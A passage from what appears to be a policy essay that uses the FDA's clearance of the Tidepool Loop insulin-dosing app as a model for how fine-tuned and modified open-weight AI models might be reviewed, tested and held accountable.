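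The modular approach does not work well for fine-tuned models. Tidepool could test its program with an imitation pump because the program and pump exchange only a few kinds of message, such as a command to deliver insulin and a confirmation. An adapter and its base model have no such limited interface, so nobody can clear an adapter separately and then assume it is safe with any model. A separate filter is more like a pump or sensor, since it receives text and returns a decision, and a regulator could set numerical standards for it as the FDA did for glucose sensors.

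### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of AI-enabled medical devices in the US can ask the FDA to approve some future changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

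Tidepool Loop has no formal plan of this kind, according to the 510k Database's *K203689 Tidepool Loop*. But the FDA did something similar when it cleared the app by reviewing Tidepool's procedures for connecting new devices, including the criteria each device must meet. Tidepool may not distribute the app with a device that hasn't met them, and a change outside the procedures could require a new submission. Look presented this as a way to add pumps and sensors without returning to the FDA each time. The idea is sensible but has little practical record here, because Tidepool seems not to have used it to get its own app onto a marketed pump, since twiist had its own clearance.

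For derivative models, the original developer could do part of this work. It might fine-tune its model on several dozen ordinary datasets, with different methods and amounts of training, then publish how well the refusals survived so that modifiers would know where to be careful. The company with the school tutor could look up the nearest case and choose a gentler method if the results were bad. It would still have to test its own version, and could publish only if that version passed, because no list of approved settings can capture details such as the sentence of context that mattered in the insecure-code experiments.

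Under an FDA plan, the same manufacturer promises to test a change, makes it, and is responsible for the result, whereas with open weights, the original developer would write the plan and a stranger would carry it out.

Drawing on work by the Partnership on AI, Tse and colleagues divide responsibility among original developers, those who adapt models, hosting services and the companies that build applications, and say that each needs its own internal procedures. This division realistically describes how models reach users, but it leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for a harmful purpose. The FDA also divides the work among several companies, but it won't clear a dosing program until its maker has shown in writing who will investigate which complaint. A scheme for modified models could adopt that requirement without the rest of device law.

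Reviews of modified AI models would have to be faster than the review of Tidepool Loop, which took 18 times as long as the roughly six weeks that active interest in an open model lasts, by Hugging Face's estimate. An assessor would have to approve a modifier's procedures once, then allow new versions as long as the modifier followed those procedures and published the results. A free, ready-made set of procedures, like the quality system Tidepool publishes, would help small modifiers more than another document telling them to be responsible. Tse and colleagues also suggest lighter measures for models well below the frontier, which would spare most hobbyists the full process.

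### Who would apply

Tidepool had strong reasons to accept a manufacturer's duties. Without clearance, it couldn't lawfully market a dosing program in the US, and most doctors wouldn't prescribe one. Clearance can also make it easier to get insurers to pay, as Bellini notes in discussing twiist's new clearance for type 2 diabetes. People who publish derivative models usually don't need permission to upload them, so a voluntary scheme would have to give them some other reason to accept similar duties.

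Companies that sell fine-tuned models to hospitals, schools or banks are the most likely applicants. Their customers already ask who will fix a fault and who will pay for it, and a record of tests would help the companies answer both questions. A company that the EU treats as the provider of a high-risk system has to do much of the work anyway.

Intermediaries that compress popular models to run on ordinary computers might be even better suited to the scheme, although they have less money at stake. They repeatedly make the same few kinds of change, so an original developer could test those changes in advance, and one careful intermediary could serve very many users. Universities and non-profits that adapt models to neglected languages might join if someone else paid for the tests. A volunteer community with one widely used model could look for an organisation willing to take responsibility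 for a fixed version, as Tidepool did for Loop, while the volunteers carry on experimenting. A developer whose derivative has 50 downloads has little to gain from the scheme and should probably be left alone.

Those who publish models without safeguards would gain almost nothing. They would have to give their names and submit to tests that their models are designed to fail, and their users want models that fail those tests. A start-up that sells such a model openly, as one did with GLM-5.3, might have more to gain, because some of its customers may be security companies that want evidence of careful management. It could accept a narrower standard, with checks on customers and tests of the few refusals it has kept. An anonymous uploader has no such customers and would have a reason to come forward only under a compulsory rule, such as the registration that Williams and colleagues propose.
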